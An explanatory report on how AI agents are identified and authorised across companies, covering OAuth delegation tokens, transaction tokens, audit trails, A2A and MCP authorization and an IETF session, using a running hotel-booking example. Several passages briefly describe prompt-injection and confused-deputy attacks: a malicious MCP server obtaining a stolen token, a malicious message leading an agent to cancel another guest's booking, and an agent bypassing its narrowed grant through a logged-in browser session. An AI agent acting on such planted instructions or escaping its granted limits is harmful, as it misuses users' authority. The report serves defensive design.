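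Each domain has exactly one transaction token service. The first hotel service to receive the agent's request sends it the access token and gets back a transaction token, which it includes in its internal calls. Because the transaction token is signed, a service along the way cannot change the price without being detected before the request reaches payment.

Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, argues that the format doesn't provide enough information about the agent or about whoever set it to work. The proposal adds two fields, actor and principal. Part of the token for Ana's room might be:

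```
{
  "iss": "https://txn.hotel.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.hotel.example",
  "sub": "booking.hotel.example",
  "txn": "booking-88213",
  "purp": "bookings.create",
  "tctx": { "nights": "1", "price": "190.00 EUR" },
  "actor": { "agent_id": "booking-agent-3" },
  "principal": "ana"
}
```

The transaction token service takes both values from the access token and must keep them unchanged in any replacement token. An agent that acts on a schedule, without a request from a person, may have no principal.

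Another optional field can hold the agent's purpose, its permitted actions and any structured permissions that Ana approved. The payment service could then enforce the €200 limit even if the hotel's login server had not. The stated purpose is less useful for such checks because it is only the agent's own description of the transaction.

### Naming both agents in one token

RFC 8693 allows one act field inside another, so a token can list a chain of agents. The hotel's access token might include:

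```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
    "sub": "booking-agent-3",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
      "sub": "travel-agent-7",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost act field names the agent making the current request, booking-agent-3. The act field inside it names the previous agent, travel-agent-7. If a third agent joined the chain, it would become the outermost entry, with the other two nested inside it.

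The iss and sub_profile lines in this example come from the OAuth Actor Profile, McGuinness's proposal for a single way to fill in the act field. The RFC doesn't require them. The iss line shows whose naming scheme an identifier belongs to, since another company might also have a travel-agent-7. A service must not assume that two identifiers refer to the same agent just because they look alike. The sub_profile line gives the actor's type, such as AI agent. If the line is missing, a service that distinguishes between types should apply its stricter rules.

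The profile would apply the same structure to cross-domain grants, access tokens and transaction tokens, and let servers announce that they support it. It also keeps the actor separate from the client_id because one client registration may cover several agents. Kasselman and colleagues instead put the agent's identifier in the client_id.

The two individual proposals aren't compatible yet. Under the Actor Profile, a transaction token would keep Ana in the `sub` field and name the current actor in `act`. Raut's token has the booking service in `sub`, Ana in `principal` and the agent in `actor`. A payment service written for the Actor Profile could therefore misread Raut's token and mistake the booking service for the customer.

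The profile standardises how a delegation is described, but each company decides whether booking-agent-3 may act for Ana. Even in a correctly formatted chain, the inner entries are weak evidence because the hotel's server signs the whole token without having authenticated travel-agent-7 itself. It includes that name because the travel company's server supplied it.

Two companion drafts address this weakness. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) adds signed receipts that show which server added each actor, so a receipt would show who vouched for travel-agent-7. The other draft, on "actor proofs" (also on the IETF's site), has each agent sign for its own step, which would show that the holder of travel-agent-7's key took part.

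### Checking that each step narrowed the authority

A list of the agents in a chain doesn't show what each one was allowed to do. Under the rule of attenuation, authority may shrink at each step of the chain but never grow. If Ana allows travel-agent-7 to spend €200 on a room, it may give booking-agent-3 a limit of €200 or €150, but not €400.

Inside the travel company, the authorization server can enforce this rule because it issues both tokens and can compare them. The hotel sees only the resulting grant. If that grant allows rooms up to €400 and has a valid signature from the travel company, the hotel cannot tell whether Ana set that limit or a faulty exchange raised it from €200. According to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), often only the issuer's own policy stops a later agent from having more authority than an earlier one, and an outside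 service cannot check whether it did.

Reece wants the hotel to be able to verify the whole chain from the token and information it has already stored, without asking the travel company about every request. Asking each time would slow bookings down and make them fail whenever the travel company's systems were offline. The travel company would also learn where and when Ana's agents used their authority. But stored information goes out of date. If Ana withdraws her permission at noon and the hotel last updated its list of cancelled grants at eleven, the booking may still succeed. Reece accepts some delay but requires a fixed maximum, after which the service must refuse the request.

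Another problem arises when the hotel has never dealt with a travel company before. Its software can fetch the company's public key but cannot establish by itself that the key belongs to the real company and not to an impostor with a similar name. Reece concedes that no mechanism removes the need to accept the first key on trust, although the two companies need to do this only once if later keys are linked to the first.

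Narrowing the grant is also not enough on its own, because the hotel has to check both that the agent may cancel bookings and that the booking is Ana's. Otherwise, a malicious message might trick the agent into cancelling another guest's room. Giving the agent all of Ana's rights would prevent this, but anyone who took over the agent would then have those rights too. If the agent can also use Ana's logged-in browser session, it can bypass the narrowed grant entirely. Reece leaves this case out of scope.

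The draft sets requirements but doesn't propose a solution. Its claim that no widely deployed mechanism meets them rests on a general comparison of types of technology, not a survey of products. Biscuit tokens, which the OpenID Foundation's whitepaper mentions, already let a service with the issuer's public key verify each narrowing of a token's authority, but they don't settle how revocation should work or how parties that don't know each other come to trust each other's keys. The OAuth group's June list also includes individual drafts on attenuating tokens and on verifiable chains of actors, so there are several competing proposals.

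| Document | Purpose | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Obtain a token in another trust domain | Adopted and approved by the steering group; version 17 in July |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Let a shared identity provider broker access | Adopted; version 04 in May, due to lapse on 22 November unless renewed |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry context inside one domain | Adopted; in the group's final review in June, version 11 in July |
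| Transaction Tokens For Agents | Add the agent and the user to that context | Individual draft from April |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Describe chains of actors consistently | Individual draft from April, due to lapse on 1 November unless renewed |
| Cross-Organizational Delegation | Set requirements for verifiable chains | Individual draft from August |

### Reconstructing the chain after a mistake

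Suppose the €340 booking goes through despite all this. Ana, the travel company and the hotel now have to work out which agent was at fault, and each company can see only part of what happened. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from a similar case. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. Ordinary logs would show the purchase but not where the instruction went wrong.

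Their proposal, known as AUDIT, has each participant record its own part. Interaction records capture what the user asked for and approved. Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom, and action records show what happened at the service. A fourth type tracks changes in permission, such as a new approval or a revocation. A shared trace identifier links the records, and each one refers to the event that led to it. In simplified form, Ana's trail might be:

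```
int-1  trace=T58                type=interaction  from=ana
       request="hotel room, at most €200"
del-2  trace=T58  parent=int-1  type=delegation   from=travel-agent-7
       to=booking-agent-3  max_price=400
act-3  trace=T58  parent=del-2  type=action       actor=booking-agent-3
       action=create_booking  price=340
```

An investigator can see that booking-agent-3 stayed within its limit and that travel-agent-7 passed on the wrong limit. The records don't show why travel-agent-7 did so, and they would not have prevented the booking, because the design is meant for use after the event.

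The trail is only useful if nobody can rewrite it. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend storing the records separately from the agent, because an agent's account of itself will not convince a third party. They also describe two optional measures that strengthen the evidence. Attestation proves which software produced a record and how it was configured, and an append-only public log makes it impossible to deny later that the record existed. The hotel's own record is a further check because it shows the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that none of this helps if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude.

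Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a BoF, a session to test whether a new working group is wanted. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held a BoF at IETF 127 in November. The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts. It set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and a proposed charter, then ten minutes for questions to gauge support. Even with strong support, a working group cannot form until the steering group approves the charter.

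The linking that helps Ana get a refund could also expose her. Flanagan, writing after the November meeting, accepts that working out liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But she worries that the information that services exchange for this purpose could let them connect one person's activities across unrelated parts of life. She imagines a traveller who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all those facts, but someone who could trace the exchanges between companies might piece them together.

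Kühlewind and Birkholz had conceded much of this in September. In their draft, they acknowledge that a trace identifier can link a user's activity across services, and that companies already use similar data from ordinary systems to profile accounts. They suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or giving each service a different one. At a company's boundary, an opaque code could replace the list of earlier agents, and the company where the chain began would keep the key to the code. The public log could hold only a hash of each conversation, although the entry would still reveal that an interaction took place and when.

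These remedies reduce what the hotel learns about Ana, but someone else then holds the full trail. With an opaque code, that is the travel company, which is also the party at fault here. Separate identifiers for each service work only if nobody needs to connect the records, but resolving a dispute over a chain of agents requires connecting them. Encrypting the trail for an independent auditor avoids both problems if the parties can agree on an auditor and Ana can trust it with a detailed history of her errands. The draft leaves the rules on redaction, retention and disclosure to later documents.

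## How A2A and MCP authenticate agents

Suppose the hotel chain from the earlier examples now offers its own agent, hotel-agent, which answers questions about rooms and takes bookings. booking-agent-3 then has to exchange messages with software that another company built, which is the purpose of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and version 1.0 appeared on 12 March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, its current host. Tyk's *A2A protocol* notes that it moved in June 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

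### One authenticated call

Every A2A server must publish an Agent Card, a JSON file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must authenticate. booking-agent-3 can fetch the hotel's card from a standard address, https://agent.hotel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. Part of the card might be:

```
{
  "name": "Hotel Agent",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agent.hotel.example",
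    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "hotel-login": {
      "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
        "flows": {
          "authorizationCode": {
            "authorizationUrl": "https://login.hotel.example/authorize",
            "tokenUrl": "https://login.hotel.example/token",
            "scopes": { "bookings:create": "Create bookings" }
          }
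        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The securitySchemes field can list OAuth, as here, or OpenID Connect, an API key, ordinary HTTP authentication such as a password, or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they open the connection. Another field, securityRequirements, lists the schemes and scopes a caller needs, for the whole agent or for a single skill. The sample card in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* still uses the field's 2025 name, security. Software should ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so a caller could miss the requirement until the server refuses a request.

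The call then proceeds as follows:

1. booking-agent-3 checks the TLS certificate of the hotel's server and chooses a scheme from the card.
2. It obtains a credential. A2A leaves this step to the scheme. For Ana's booking, the agent could use the cross-domain grant described earlier.
3. It puts the credential in the HTTP header of every request.
4. hotel-agent authenticates each request and then applies its own rules on what the caller may do. If it refuses, its reply should explain how to authenticate.

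The request itself might be:

```
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.hotel.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
Authorization: Bearer ...

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Book a room for one night, at most €200." }]
  }
}
```

The role field can mislead. ROLE_USER refers to the calling client, here booking-agent-3, and not to Ana.

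A2A deliberately adds no authentication method of its own. Its specification treats agents "as standard enterprise applications", and its guiding principles favour standards that developers already understand. A company can therefore put an A2A agent behind the login server and security gateway it already runs. But this also means A2A sets no minimum for how much a credential must reveal. It permits fixed API keys, for example, which the workload draft by Kasselman and colleagues rejects for agents.

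### From the 2025 text to version 1.0

In May 2025, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* was at version 0.2.1 and left more of the security to each developer.

| | Version 0.2.1 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Cards | No provision | Optional; callers should verify a signature before trusting a card |
| Permission checks | The server authorises requests by its own policy | The server must check every operation, still by its own policy |
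| Credentials needed mid-task | The client sends them in a later message | The agent obtains them outside the conversation by default |
| Mutual TLS | Not among the schemes | Among the schemes |

A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. But the signature may include a link to that key, so an impostor could sign a false card and link to their own key. The specification allows callers to keep a store of trusted keys, which would catch this, but doesn't require one. The difficulty that Reece describes remains for a hotel that the travel company has never dealt with, because somebody has to accept the first key on trust.

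The stricter permission checks matter because A2A organises work into tasks, each with an identifier that a client can use later to read the results or cancel the work. hotel-agent may be handling tasks for dozens of travel companies. Under version 1.0, it must show each caller only the tasks that caller is allowed to see, and it must check the caller's permission before doing anything that would reveal whether a task exists. The hotel decides which tasks each caller may see. If the travel company uses one credential for all its customers, the hotel can hide Ana's booking from a rival company but cannot tell whether a request to cancel it comes from Ana or another customer.

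The third change concerns an agent that finds partway through a task that it lacks authority. Suppose hotel-agent can only offer a room at €230 and needs approval for it. It moves its task to the TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED state and explains what it needs. booking-agent-3, which is working on a task for travel-agent-7, can move its own task to the same state, and so on until the request reaches Ana. The 2025 text already had this state, but it had the client pass the new credential along in a message, which every agent along a chain could read. Version 1.0 recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that asked for it. If the parties agree to use messages anyway, the credential should work only for that agent.

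### Who is asking, and with what limits

All this identifies the caller, but not necessarily the person the call is made for. A2A messages have no field for the user, so the hotel learns about Ana only if the credential names her. An OAuth token with sub and act fields can name her, but A2A also accepts an API key that identifies only the travel company.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how Eon, a cloud data company, passed users' identities to three of its AI assistant's agents that had to run outside the main program. A term such as "active customer" can mean different things across a company's teams and regions, so the answer to a question depends on who is asking. Without the user's identity, a remote agent would answer as a service account. Eon therefore wrote the user and session into A2A's context identifier,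 a field for grouping related messages. The remote agent reads them from that field and looks up data with the user's own token.

Schifter warns others against copying this too quickly, because it works only when one company controls both ends. A2A version 1.0 also discourages clients from creating their own context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them. Eon still runs version 0.3 and would choose A2A again, but Schifter would like the protocol to have a proper place for the asker's identity. This is one company's experience, but the specification also shows that such a place is missing.

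Ana's €200 limit has even less protection, because it appears only in the text of the message and hotel-agent has to interpret that text correctly. The card can list a separate permission for each skill, but the request doesn't name a skill. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that the receiving agent has to infer the operation from free text, so a policy engine between the two agents has no operation name to check.

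### Limiting authority to one task

Cisco created the open-source project AGNTCY and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to a supporter's statement in the foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. AGNTCY's remedy is task-based access control, which would tie an agent's authority to a specific task instead of to the agent in general.

Only part of it exists. An administrator at the travel company can already list the tools that booking-agent-3 may call, forbid others, and require approval for some. When the agent calls a tool that needs approval, a person gets a notification showing the caller, tool and service. The system checks the rules at every call, so a change can take effect at the next one, without waiting for a token to expire. However, the rules apply to everything the agent does, so permission to create bookings covers every trip, not only Ana's.

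Under the full proposal, Ana's approval would produce a token that is valid for one task. In simplified form:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "booking-agent-3",
      "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" }
    }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-71" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "locations": ["https://mcp.hotel.example"],
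    "datatypes": ["booking"]
  }]
}
```

AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet. It still has to define their format, connect its approval step to A2A's TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, and create an A2A extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. A caller could declare more authority than it has, so AGNTCY says that a declaration may only narrow what the caller could already do, and that the receiving agent must still enforce its own policy.

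The proposal resembles McGuinness's missions, since both attach permissions to a unit of work. AGNTCY acknowledges that a service can check the action, the resource and the task identifier, but can't enforce the user's overall objective, which is ordinary prose that only helps the person who approves. The structured permissions could include a price ceiling, although AGNTCY's example has no amount in it. A2A's maintainers seem content to leave the matter to others. In their working draft, they explicitly decline to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

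### MCP and tokens for a single server

Unlike A2A, MCP connects an agent to tools and data. The hotel could offer a tool called create_booking through an MCP server, and booking-agent-3 would call it by name without going through hotel-agent.

MCP is much more specific than A2A about how to authenticate. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but a server that supports it over HTTP should follow a set procedure based on OAuth 2.1. The MCP server is the resource server, the agent, or the application that runs it, is the client, and the authorization server is separate. A tool that runs on the user's computer should skip the procedure and take its credentials from the local environment.

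The most important rule concerns the token's audience, the service named in its aud field. When booking-agent-3 asks for a token, it must specify the MCP server it intends to use:

```
POST /token
grant_type=authorization_code
  &client_id=https://travel.example/agents/booking.json
  &code=...
  &code_verifier=...
  &resource=https://mcp.hotel.example
```

The resource line specifies the audience the authorization server should put in the token, and the hotel's MCP server must check that it is the token's audience.

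Suppose Ana's agent also connects to a malicious MCP server that claims to offer tourist information. That server directs the agent to the hotel chain's real login page for a token. Ana recognises the page and approves. Without the resource line, the agent could receive a token that works at the hotel and pass it to the malicious server. The line ties the token to the malicious server, so the hotel refuses it. WorkOS says the requirement exists to prevent this kind of theft.

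If the hotel's MCP server accepted the token anyway, it would become a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its own authority on someone else's behalf. The reservation system behind it trusts the MCP server, so it would carry out any instructions from a thief that the server passed on. Checking the token's audience prevents this. An agent misled by hidden instructions in a web page is also a confused deputy, but the audience check doesn't stop it because its token has the right audience.

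The protection also depends on the authorization server. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to send the resource line even to authorization servers that don't support it. The requirement dates from the June 2025 revision, but WorkOS reports, without figures, that the resource line and the audience check are still widely omitted.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

Yoshiyuki Tabata explains six changes to these rules in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

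| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clearer guidance on finding the right authorization server | Keep clients from asking the wrong one for a token |
| Clients must check the issuer's name if an authorization response includes it | Keep clients from mistaking one server's response for another's |
| Clients that register themselves automatically must state whether they are web or native applications | Let the server apply suitable checks |
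| A client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them | Prevent their reuse at another server |
| Clients keep the scopes they asked for earlier when they ask for more | Avoid losing access partway through a task |
| Guidance on requesting refresh tokens, which a client trades for new access tokens | Support tasks that outlast one access token |

Tabata concedes that none of this is new to OAuth. These precautions matter more in MCP because one agent may use many servers, each with its own authorization server, and has more chances to confuse them. The last two changes help with the long-running tasks that worried South in the OpenID Foundation's whitepaper. Their drawback is that an agent that keeps its old scopes each time it asks for new ones can end up with more access than its current step needs.

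The revision also changes how a hotel's server identifies an unfamiliar client. It deprecates automatic registration, in which the client signs itself up with each authorization server, and instead recommends Client ID Metadata Documents, a draft that the OAuth working group has adopted. The client's identifier is a web address, like the one in the request above, from which the hotel's server fetches the client's details and public key. This eases a problem with the on-behalf-of draft, which would have required the hotel's server to recognise every travel company's agents in advance. The hotel can see that whoever controls travel.example published this client, but it still has to decide whether to trust that company. None of the six changes adds a field for the agent or a limit on what it may spend.

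### A shared foundation

On 17 August 2026, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A would move to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that started in December 2025 and already hosted MCP. The foundation announced the move the same day in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). On 27 August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed that the foundation had accepted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project.

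The announcement contains a promise of neutral governance but no mention of common authentication rules. A2A and MCP still differ in ways that matter to Ana's booking. A request for approval would appear as "input_required" in MCP's optional extension for long tasks, whereas A2A uses TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED. AGNTCY observes that if the extension became part of MCP's core, a single decision by Ana could appear under both names, and software in between would have to translate.

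### The IETF's dispute over its own role

While A2A and MCP were becoming established at the Linux Foundation, some IETF participants wanted to form an IETF working group on agent communication. They made their case at agentproto, a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session in Vienna on 23 July 2026. Speakers from companies including Huawei, Nokia, Cisco and Alibaba proposed a new layer between protocols such as A2A and the network underneath. It would keep track of long interactions that involve several agents and a mix of text, audio and video. In one example, a user changes a business trip by cancelling the hotel but keeping the flight, and the instruction has to reach the right agents at different companies.

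The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The IETF's draft minutes give the results, which were not binding.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem clear, solvable and worth solving? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is there a clear need for interoperability? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
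| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People in the room favoured forming a group with the proposed charter by three to one, but rejected the charter's scope by about the same margin. Many apparently wanted the IETF to do the work but had not agreed on what it was. The gap between the last two rows may be more worrying, since a protocol needs people to build it.

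Among the supporters, Suhas Nandakumar pointed to duplicated effort, because dozens of agent frameworks each send messages in their own way and developers have to write custom code for every pair. Lionel Morand argued that the IETF was the right place for the work because the solution would build on its protocols. Cullen Jennings wanted security well beyond current practice and saw the IETF's rigour as a reason to do the work there.

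Some doubted that anyone would adopt the result. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the A2A and MCP communities, which already handle sessions at scale, would rebuild on a new IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber noted that MCP was about to remove sessions altogether. Richard Barnes thought the problem might be one for applications to solve. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting for others to produce a working example, because the authorization information agents would pass around is very complicated and nobody had shown that agents can handle it safely.

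Several speakers favoured a smaller project. Ted Hardie, who wanted to keep missions separate from authorization, proposed a protocol for passing context across trust boundaries. He thought this would look less like a replacement for A2A and MCP. Brian Trammell wanted to limit the scope to the few basic functions that agents need and existing protocols lack.

Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, expected the OAuth working group to settle what an agent may do and how to communicate that policy. The minutes record this as his view, not as a decision of the meeting. Kathleen Moriarty questioned whether OAuth fits agents at all and mentioned the alternatives from Hardt and from Kasselman. Naveed Ihsanullah raised a gap that neither group clearly covers. OAuth and WIMSE provide credentials that expire, but an auditor investigating Ana's booking months later needs a lasting record of who was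 responsible for the agent.

The session ended with the charter still open for revision, and a contributor from MCP had already submitted a change to its text. Charles Eckel, the responsible IETF area director, promised a new mailing list where the chairs would confirm the results and rework the scope. Krishnan asked for a deadline on comments to keep the effort from losing momentum.
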